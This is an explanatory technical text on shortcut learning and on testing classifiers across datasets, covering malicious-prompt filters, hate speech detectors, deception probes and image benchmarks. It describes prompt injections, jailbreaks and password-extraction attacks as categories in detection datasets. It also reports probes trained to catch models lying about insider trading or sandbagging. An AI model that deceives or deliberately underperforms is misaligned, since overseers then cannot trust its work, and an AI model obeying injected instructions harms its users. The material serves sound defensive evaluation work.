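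Some of what BERT learned transferred, since its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100% although it hadn't trained on any. But its accuracy on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" fell from 100% to 0%. Every passive premise in the added data had been paired with a hypothesis that didn't follow from it, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed". A developer who adds counterfactual examples should therefore include both labels for each new pattern, and test on patterns that the additions don't contain.

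### Reweighting groups

Reweighting, which makes some examples count for more in training, can also target a single known feature. In the invented toxicity data, 50% of the comments with an identity term are toxic, compared with 9.6% of the others and 12% overall. If these were training data, the developer could give each comment the weight

weight = p(label) / p(label | feature).

A harmless comment with an identity term gets a weight of 0.88/0.5, or 1.76, and a toxic one gets 0.12/0.5, or 0.24. After weighting, toxic comments make up 12% of those with an identity term and 12% of those without, so the term no longer predicts the label. Giving all four groups equal total weight is simpler and also removes the correlation, but it makes half of the weighted data toxic, so the classifier's scores will be too high for real traffic unless the developer corrects them.

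The weighting method for MultiNLI described earlier applies the same idea to everything in the hypothesis that predicts the label. It improved performance on JOCI but reduced it on MultiNLI. Improving a classifier's results on a worst-group test can similarly reduce its performance on the original benchmark. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each group is in use and how serious errors on that group are.

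Reweighting also works only if the rare groups contain enough varied examples. In MultiNLI, the 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut would need about eight times their normal weight to balance the 2,158 that support it. But 133 of them have a negation in the premise and not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" / "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could label these correctly by learning that such a negation means contradiction, while keeping the original shortcut. Giving these pairs more weight would also strengthen the negation rule.

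Reweighting cannot help if a group has no examples. An earlier lie detector whose training data contained no disobedient true answers would need new examples of the kind that von Klinski and colleagues wrote. Reweighting may also fail with a large model that can memorise every training example, because the model may get the rare examples right in training whatever their weight and still use the shortcut on new inputs. Wang and Culotta cite a study by Sagawa and colleagues which found that models with more parameters than their training data requires can rely more on spurious correlations.

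### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

Each of these tests covers only the features that someone chose to vary. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong on some variations of a test example but can't confirm that it is right on all of them, because nobody can write every possible variation. A toxicity classifier that is equally accurate on comments with and without identity terms may still rely on spelling, length or dialect.

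The "Did you lie?" probe shows that a classifier can pass several tests for confounders and still fail another. On Gemma 4, it had an AUC of at least 0.99 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance. On role-play, its AUC was 1.00 with separate prompts but 0.17 with the shared prompt. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders they haven't identified, and expect that some could cause errors in their own probe too.

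A failed test is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how often the classifier will fail in use. That also depends on how common the affected inputs are, which the developer has to find out. BERT's 4% accuracy on one part of HANS would hardly matter if the user's texts never contained such sentences, while a much smaller weakness on harmless comments with identity terms could cause a large share of a filter's false alarms.

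Because role-play changes many things at once, the shared-prompt test revealed a failure that the three targeted sets had missed. Datasets that other people collected for their own purposes can also reveal failures that targeted sets miss, since they differ from the training data in ways the classifier's developer didn't choose.

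## Testing on datasets left out of training

Developers building a filter for malicious prompts can choose from dozens of public datasets. They usually pool several and set aside a random part for testing. The test data is then varied, but it comes from the same datasets as the training data. To measure how a classifier does on data from a new source, developers have to keep at least one whole dataset out of training.

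### Learning the dataset instead of the task

Suppose half of a pool is harmless office email from one dataset and the other half is jailbreaks from another. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get a language model to ignore its safety rules, often by telling a story. In this pool, any feature that distinguishes emails from stories also distinguishes harmless text from harmful text. A classifier that has learned only to recognise email will score almost 100% on a random split, but it will let through an attack that arrives in an email.

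In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this problem with 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, direct requests for harmful content, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that a language model will process, such as a web page. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

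A classifier could score well on these datasets just by recognising which one each prompt came from. Given the datasets' sizes, it would be right about 90% of the time if it always gave the most common label in the prompt's dataset. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97.

A classifier can easily learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a dataset-identity classifier to do this using features of a language model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. A developer can run the same check on any pool of datasets. High accuracy doesn't prove that a filter uses the source, since datasets on different topics are easy to tell apart, but it does mean that testing on a random split can't rule out that it does.

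### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing has six steps:

1. Collect datasets from sources that are as different as possible, convert their labels to one definition, and remove texts that appear in more than one dataset.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train the classifier on all the others, and use only those to choose its settings and threshold.
4. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
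5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each dataset.
6. Report the result for each dataset, next to the result from an ordinary random split.

On an entirely malicious dataset, accuracy is the same as recall. On an entirely harmless one, it is one minus the false positive rate.

Step 3 is easy to break by accident. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) followed it in a LODO test on 13 safety datasets, tuning and validating only on the datasets used for training. When comparing several language models, Fomin used LODO accuracy to choose which layer's activations to use, which probably makes those results slightly too good. Duplicates can have the same effect, because copies of the left-out prompts may remain in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, and that all of these prompts were harmless ones.

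Step 6 includes results for every dataset because an average can hide differences between them. Faulkner and colleagues had a language model predict whether a guardrail's decisions were correct. For one guardrail, Qwen3Guard, the predictions were on average 8.5 percentage points more accurate than assuming that every decision was correct, but they were more accurate on only six of the 13 datasets.

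### Results for malicious prompts

Fomin's main classifier applied logistic regression to the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, which splits the pooled data at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which tests on each dataset after training on the others, its AUC was 0.912. The chance that a random harmless prompt scored above a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

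The gap was 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Gemma 3 27B, 15.4 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 for Qwen 3.5 2B. All four probes had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, which gave no sign that the two Qwen probes would do so much worse on new datasets.

Some of the gap may come from how the LODO AUC was calculated. A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so Fomin ranked the held-out predictions from all the datasets together. These came from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scores may not be on quite the same scale.

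Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't have this problem. Six of the datasets came with their own test splits, which allows a direct comparison:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
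| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The false positive rate on Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe had not trained on any of them. Entirely malicious or harmless datasets aren't the only cause of the gap, since it averaged 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets. (Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious.)

A probe can do worse on a left-out dataset because it relied on features specific to the other datasets, or because it never saw that kind of attack in training. Mosscap, for example, consists of attempts to make a model reveal a password, which almost no other dataset in the pool contains. LODO doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Both can also occur in real use, so the lower LODO figure is the better guide to performance on a new source. The remedies differ, though, and if a kind of attack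 was missing, the remedy is to add examples of it to the training data.

### Which features depend on a particular dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Logistic regression gives every feature a weight, and Fomin checked how much of that weight remained when each dataset was left out. If w is a feature's weight with all the datasets in training, and w₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset i, then

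retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the classifier is trained on all the datasets, 0.06 when Jayavibhav is left out, and about 1.9 when any one of the others is left out. Its retention is 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depends on Jayavibhav. Fomin found a feature with this retention that was also active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones. Someone who checked only how often it was active on each class would have thought it was a good sign of an attack.

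Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counted these as shortcuts. The cutoff is a choice, and the share would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. On Gemma 3 27B, 44% of the top 50 features had a retention below 0.5.

Removing the 14 features hardly changed average AUC on the mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Retention can help a developer decide which features to trust when explaining why a prompt was flagged, but deleting features with low retention doesn't fix the classifier.

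### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin also tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its training datasets, the first six on Llama 3.1 8B and the last on Gemma 3 27B.

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
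| Weight examples by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to detect attacks. The remedy's effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, in which the attacks are hidden in the output of software tools. A plausible reason for the fall is that the format of a tool's output both identifies InjecAgent and helps to make its attacks recognisable.

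Fomin did not try every setting, and a better version of one of these methods might work. But a developer would need to run LODO again to check whether reweighting or balancing has solved the problem.

### Differences between base models and judge prompts

LODO results for one language model may not hold for another, so anyone who switches a probe to a different model needs to repeat the whole test. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of its attacks using Llama 3.1 8B's activations and none using Qwen 3.5 2B's. A larger model didn't guarantee a better result. With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe caught 28.7% using a middle layer and 64.8% using the last layer.

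Another option is to ask a language model directly whether a prompt is malicious. Such a judge needs no training data, but its results depend heavily on the instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions and tested it on injections hidden in outside text:

| Instructions to the judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to classify | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| The same, naming this type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
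| Three worked examples added | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security analyst also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Since the wording can work well on one dataset but not another, a developer should choose it using some datasets and test it on others, as with a trained classifier's settings.

### Testing a classifier that someone else trained

Developers often use a released classifier that they can't retrain with one of its datasets left out. They can still test it on data it wasn't trained on, if they can find out what it was trained on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested prompt injection detectors this way. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools for tasks such as banking and email.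 PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

Checking a test set for text copied from the training data isn't enough, because the form of the training examples also matters. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. The comparison is rough because the second group has only nine instructions, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

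### Hate speech across datasets

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, collected 13 datasets and kept only their English tweets. They trained models on individual datasets, tested them on the others, and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets. One model trained on a dataset about sexism scored 87% on that dataset and 52% on another whose hateful tweets were also mostly sexist.

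Training on all the datasets together gave better results. A model called TimeLMs had an average macro-F1 of 70.7%, compared with 61.0% when it trained on the best single dataset. But the pooled model had trained on part of every dataset in the test, so its score, like one from a random split, doesn't measure performance on datasets left out of training.

A higher score on a left-out dataset can be misleading. In DEAP, a dataset about prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic, about 97% of the tweets are hateful. A BERT model trained on the best single dataset scored 19.8% on DEAP, and one trained on the pooled data scored 49.3%, the same as calling every tweet hateful. The pooled model had probably learned that tweets on this topic are hateful.

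Antypas and Camacho-Collados also labelled 171 new tweets that came from none of the datasets. On these, TimeLMs scored 63.7% after training on the full pool of about 58,000 tweets, but 70.6% after training on a sample of 1,146 with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets. The other four types of model also scored higher after training on the smaller balanced sample. Only 20 of the new tweets were hateful, so this is weak evidence that some of the benefit of pooling is specific to the pooled datasets.

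A low score on another dataset may also mean that the dataset is hard. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a model on OLID, a dataset of English tweets. Its macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's test data and 0.431 on the English part of another dataset, MLMA. It fell further, to 0.366 on MLMA's French part and 0.254 on its Arabic part. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences between datasets matter more than differences between languages, and attribute the drop in English mainly to different labelling standards.

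Their own later results suggest that the change of dataset explains only part of the drop. When they added half of the MLMA data to the training set, the best model still scored only 0.538 on the English tweets in the other half, recovering about 0.11 of the 0.36 drop. Much of the rest may be because MLMA is hard to score well on, perhaps because 88% of its English tweets count as offensive and macro-F1 gives the other 12% half of the weight. To measure how much performance drops because of a change of dataset, a developer should compare the transferred classifier with one trained on the new dataset, and test both on the same examples.

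### When datasets define the label differently

Hate speech datasets also differ in how they define hate. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 85.3% on one hate speech benchmark and 55.5% on another, Measuring Hate Speech. The second benchmark rates posts on a continuous scale, so someone has to choose a cutoff for calling a post hateful. F1 also varies with the share of posts that are hateful, so the 30-point difference can't all be attributed to the classifier.

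Researchers who combine datasets must decide how to treat posts labelled "offensive". *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts them as hate, and warns that this simplification affects comparisons between datasets. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) counts them as not hate. Antypas and Camacho-Collados dropped them from one dataset, which left 5,451 of its 24,783 tweets. The same filter can therefore score well under one rule and badly under another.

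Two studies can label even the same dataset differently. Antypas and Camacho-Collados used MLMA under another name and treated none of its tweets as harmless, while Ren and colleagues counted 12% of its English tweets as harmless. When a classifier does badly on one left-out dataset, the people who enforce the policy should relabel a sample of the classifier's errors to see whether the dataset tests a different task.

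### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

A left-out dataset of deceptive answers can still be very similar to the training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a model's lies about geography had a perfect AUC on lies about science and history. But all three sets used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. A test like this shows that a probe works across topics, but doesn't show that it works across kinds of deception.

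Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used datasets that differ more. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios, then tested it on two datasets in which a model may lie about insider trading and one on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a task. AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on these datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information.

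Yoo and Skapars then looked for a part of the activations on which a probe would transfer better. They took the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, which are the independent directions along which its activations vary most. From these, they selected one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUC on the new dataset. With about 15 components, a probe still trained only on role-play reached an AUC of 0.929 on the harder insider trading dataset, and with about 14 it reached 0.832 on sandbagging.

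The search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so it shows what is possible but can't be used to choose components before those examples are available. To choose components without them, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-play answers that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described what each component seemed to represent and rated how well that would generalise. A probe using the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on the harder insider trading dataset, which closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. On sandbagging, it scored 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave little or no improvement.

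This result is more encouraging than Fomin's attempt to remove the directions that identify a dataset. But it involved one language model, one training dataset and two test datasets with room for improvement, and the smallest gain was on the dataset least like the training data. Yoo and Skapars didn't combine several training datasets, which would be the obvious alternative for a developer who has several.

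### Leaving out whole categories

Leaving out one dataset is a mild test if a similar one stays in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin left out both at once, the probe's recall on them fell from 71% to 45%.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested safety routers by leaving whole categories of requests out of training. A safety router chooses which of several language models should answer a request by predicting, from the request's text, whether each model's answer would be harmful. On the HELM Safety benchmark, with 393 requests in seven categories and answers from 44 models, these predictions had an AUC of 0.856 with random splits and 0.651 when the test categories were left out of training. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that the higher figure is legitimate if future requests will come from the same categories. The lower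 figure is the relevant one for a router that has to deal with new kinds of attack.

Leaving out categories can also change which system looks better. Researchers usually compare a router with always using the single safest model, and some choose that model from the test results. With categories left out and all 44 models available, the model chosen this way gave no harmful answers, while the router gave harmful answers to 8.2% of the test requests. But nobody could have known in advance to choose that model. The model that was safest on the training categories is a more realistic comparison, and it gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the test requests, about three points more than the router.

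A model chosen on the test data gained an advantage of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with random splits, depending on how many models were available, and 4.5 to 11.3 points with categories left out. Only three of seven safety benchmarks showed a clear increase under the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. On HELM Safety, much of the increase came from copyright requests. Without them, the average increase for pairs of models fell from 4.1 to 1.1 points. With so few categories, a developer should check whether one of them accounts for most of a result.

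The harmless examples need to come from new sources too. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false positives. But the harmless prompts for training and testing were different examples from the same pool, so the detector may have learned to recognize that pool and flag everything else. The result is good evidence that the detector catches new attacks, but it gives little indication of how often it would flag harmless prompts from other sources.

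### From left-out datasets to real traffic

The left-out datasets may not resemble the inputs that a classifier receives in use. LODO will overstate the classifier's performance in use if the datasets were all collected the same way, and understate it if they are stranger or harder than real inputs. Fomin also warns that LODO doesn't test how well a classifier holds up against attackers who adapt to it.

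The false positive rate in use also depends on the mix of inputs. Under LODO, Fomin's probe had a false positive rate of 17.4% on Enron emails and 0.4% on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. If harmless traffic were half emails and half instructions of these kinds, the overall rate would be 8.9%. If only 1% were emails, it would be about 0.6%. LODO can't establish which rate is closer to the truth, because it doesn't measure what users send.

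Developers who are allowed to label a random sample of real traffic can measure performance on it directly. But as Faulkner and colleagues note, privacy rules and contracts often prevent staff from reading users' inputs, and LODO may then be the closest available substitute.

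## Whether a higher benchmark score still picks the better classifier

Developers often need to know only which of several classifiers is best. A benchmark score may be good enough for that even if it is much too high. Suppose one classifier is 92% accurate on a benchmark and 70% accurate in use, while another is 95% accurate on the benchmark and 76% in use. The benchmark overstates the accuracy of both by about 20 points, but a developer who chose the one with the higher score would still get the better classifier.

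Predicting how well a classifier will do in use is a separate problem from predicting which of two classifiers will do better. Most of the evidence on comparing classifiers comes from image recognition, where researchers have tested thousands of models on both old and new data.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

The rebuilt ImageNet test set mentioned earlier comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The team also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using 2,000 new images from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Two team members labelled the new images, a job paid students had done for the original dataset.

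For ImageNet, the team collected new photographs from Flickr. To match the original process, they chose photographs with similar upload dates and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who accepted its label is called its selection frequency. For each class, the team picked ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

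Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
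| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A model's accuracy on the new ImageNet test set was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the original set, minus 20.2 points. Each point gained on the original set therefore came with slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the original test images, because the latest models should then have lost the most accuracy on the new set. Recht and colleagues note that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

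Accuracy depended heavily on how the team selected the photographs. When they chose only photographs that at least 70% of workers had accepted, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original instead of 11.8. With the most widely accepted photographs, it was 2.1 points above. All three test sets were correctly labelled and came from the same pool, and the old scores predicted the new ones well on each.

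Small differences in score are less reliable for picking the better classifier. Although scores correlated very strongly across all the models, PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared on the new images. A developer choosing between filters that score 95.0% and 95.4% shouldn't expect the benchmark to show which is better.

### How much of the ImageNet drop was a statistical error

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that most of the drop came from how the team matched selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per photograph, a measured frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one.

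For example, suppose every photograph is either easy, meaning 90% of all workers would accept it, or hard, meaning 60% would. If ten workers see each photograph, exactly eight will accept an easy one 19% of the time and a hard one 12% of the time. If three quarters of ImageNet's photographs are easy, only 17% of those with a measured frequency of 80% are hard. If three quarters of the Flickr pool is hard, 65% of its photographs with that measured frequency are hard. Matching the two sets on measured frequency would therefore give the new test set a larger share of hard photographs than ImageNet has.

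Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, which were supposed to match. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The estimate depends on their statistical model, and two simpler methods left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained. Their explanation also predicted that matching with fewer judgements per photograph would increase the drop, and it grew from 12 to 14 points when they used five workers' judgements instead of ten.

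Anyone who rebuilds a hate speech test set by matching how many raters found each post hateful could make the same mistake. A simple check is to select posts using some raters' labels and measure agreement using the other raters' labels.

### The linear relation between old and new accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pattern also holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data.

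The points lie close to a straight line if both axes use a probit scale. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the line is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v.

Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. If u is 1 and v is −1, a model that scored 98% on the old data scores 84% on the new data, and one that scored 84% scores 50%. The first loses 14 points and the second loses 34, but the first still scores higher.

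Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of a test set's examples follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)).

A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing their ranking. The model assumes that the same skill matters on both test sets. A shortcut violates this assumption because relying on the shortcut raises a classifier's accuracy on one test set and lowers it on the other.

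Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 when all the points are on the line. It was 0.997 for another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, it was 0.881 for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those that hadn't. In the datasets where they varied the amount of training data, the length of training or the settings, models moved along the line.

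The relation failed on some shifts. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in images of tissue from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals had accuracies on the new one ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. So it is hard to tell in advance whether a shift will preserve the ranking.

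### Effective robustness

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its original score. The prediction comes from the line fitted to models trained only on the original dataset. On ImageNet, a model with 80% original accuracy should get about 68.6% on the new test set. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

A model with higher effective robustness isn't always the better choice. If another model scores 84% on the original test set and 73% on the new one, it is exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is zero, but it is still more accurate on the new data. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training method does more than raise the benchmark score. Training on other data sometimes does, although collecting more of the same kind usually doesn't.

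Estimating the line requires many models with a wide range of scores. A developer with only two classifiers can't calculate their effective robustness, but can compare their accuracy on the shifted data.

### Prevalence can reverse a ranking

These studies compare accuracy on datasets where no class is very rare. For a filter, a change in prevalence can reverse the ranking even if recall and the false positive rate (FPR) stay the same. Here are two invented filters:

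| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| F1 when 50% of messages are harmful | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| F1 when 0.7% are harmful | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Precision when 0.7% are harmful | 12% | 37% |

Filter A scores higher on a balanced benchmark, but at a prevalence of 0.7% its flags are about a third as likely to be right as the other filter's. A higher threshold might make filter A competitive again, so a fair comparison first sets each filter's threshold for the expected prevalence. This reversal is easy to predict with the precision formula, unlike reversals caused by what a classifier has learned.

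### Wrong labels can reverse the relation

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy labels can make models with higher benchmark accuracy do worse on shifted data. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, then made some of the labels wrong. They trained networks until the networks reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on digits whose colour predicted the label less reliably. The networks that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were wrong.

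The same reversal occurred in more than 400 models trained on satellite images, where the region was correlated with the label and the label noise rate was 50%. Without the noise, the relation was positive again, so the spurious feature alone didn't cause the reversal. The relation was also positive, though weaker, for models that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training had stopped early.

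A classifier can reproduce a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the task. If a harmless post is labelled hateful, the classifier might give some weight to a rare spelling in the post to fit that label. One such weight hardly affects the benchmark score. But if a classifier has 200 of them, each 0.02, a shift that moves all these details by one unit in the same direction changes its output by 4, which may be enough to reverse its answer. More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding noisy data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

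The reversal appeared at a noise rate of 50%, which is extreme for crowdsourced labels, and not when few labels were wrong. A reversal is more plausible for hate speech, where workers often disagree. The experiments also used random noise, but errors in crowd labels are often systematic and can distort a ranking in other ways, as they did for ImageNet.

A simple precaution is to save copies of the classifier during training and compare them on shifted data. If an earlier copy does better there despite a lower benchmark score, the later one may have memorised wrong labels.

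### Equal scores can hide different rules

A benchmark can't rank classifiers that get the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. How these classifiers behave on other data may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

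A dataset that rewards the wrong rule is a different problem. For example, D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks contained information that the photographed skin might not, so a classifier needed them to get the best possible score. Any classifier trained well on that data would have the same fault.

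In an underspecified problem, the correct rule would score as well as a shortcut, but nothing in the training data favours it. MultiNLI comes close, since its training data contains very few pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and found it in all four. Models trained in the same way had similar benchmark scores, but their results on stress tests varied with choices as arbitrary as the random seed.

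A developer can check for this by training, say, five copies of a classifier with different seeds and testing each on the challenge sets and left-out datasets. If all five fail in the same way, the cause is probably a shortcut in the training data, which then needs to change. If their results differ widely, the developer can choose a copy that does well, usually without lowering the benchmark score. The developer then needs to confirm the choice on a second shifted dataset, because the best of five results is partly luck.

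The same problem arises when every candidate scores close to 100%, as Fomin's four probes for malicious prompts did on random splits.

### Whether tests on shifted data can detect shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a linear relation between old and new accuracy reveals a weakness in the shifted test data, rather than showing that shortcuts rarely matter. If the spurious features still predict the label in that data, a classifier that relies on them will do well on both test sets. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and show that the linear relation disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still had the linear relation.

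Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model learned to look for the tube. Testing the model at a second hospital wouldn't reveal the problem if most of the patients there had also been treated, so the test needs X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes.

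Models that score higher on a benchmark can also do better on some examples in a single shifted dataset and worse on others. Suppose classifier A scores 90% on a benchmark and classifier B scores 94%. On half of a shifted dataset, A gets 80% and B gets 90%. On the other half, where a shortcut fails, A gets 70% and B gets 66%. B is better overall, by 78% to 75%, but worse for anyone whose inputs resemble the second half.

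In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset, then used an optimisation method to find subsets of the shifted data on which models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to have lower accuracy. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from another hospital system, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the selected subset contained 25,000 of the 52,823 comments, and the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

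A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so the team measured the correlations on models that the search had not used. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. The negative subsets are therefore not just difficult or mislabelled examples. Such subsets were much smaller in other datasets, and the largest in PACS, a dataset of drawings and photographs, had only 6% of the examples.

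Identifying what the examples in a subset have in common is harder. In the X-rays, one group of lung conditions was only modestly more common in the selected subset (68%) than overall (61%). A developer of a toxicity filter knows from this research that a better average can hide worse results on many comments, but still has to work out which comments those are, for example by comparing candidate classifiers on groups of comments defined by identity terms or dialect.

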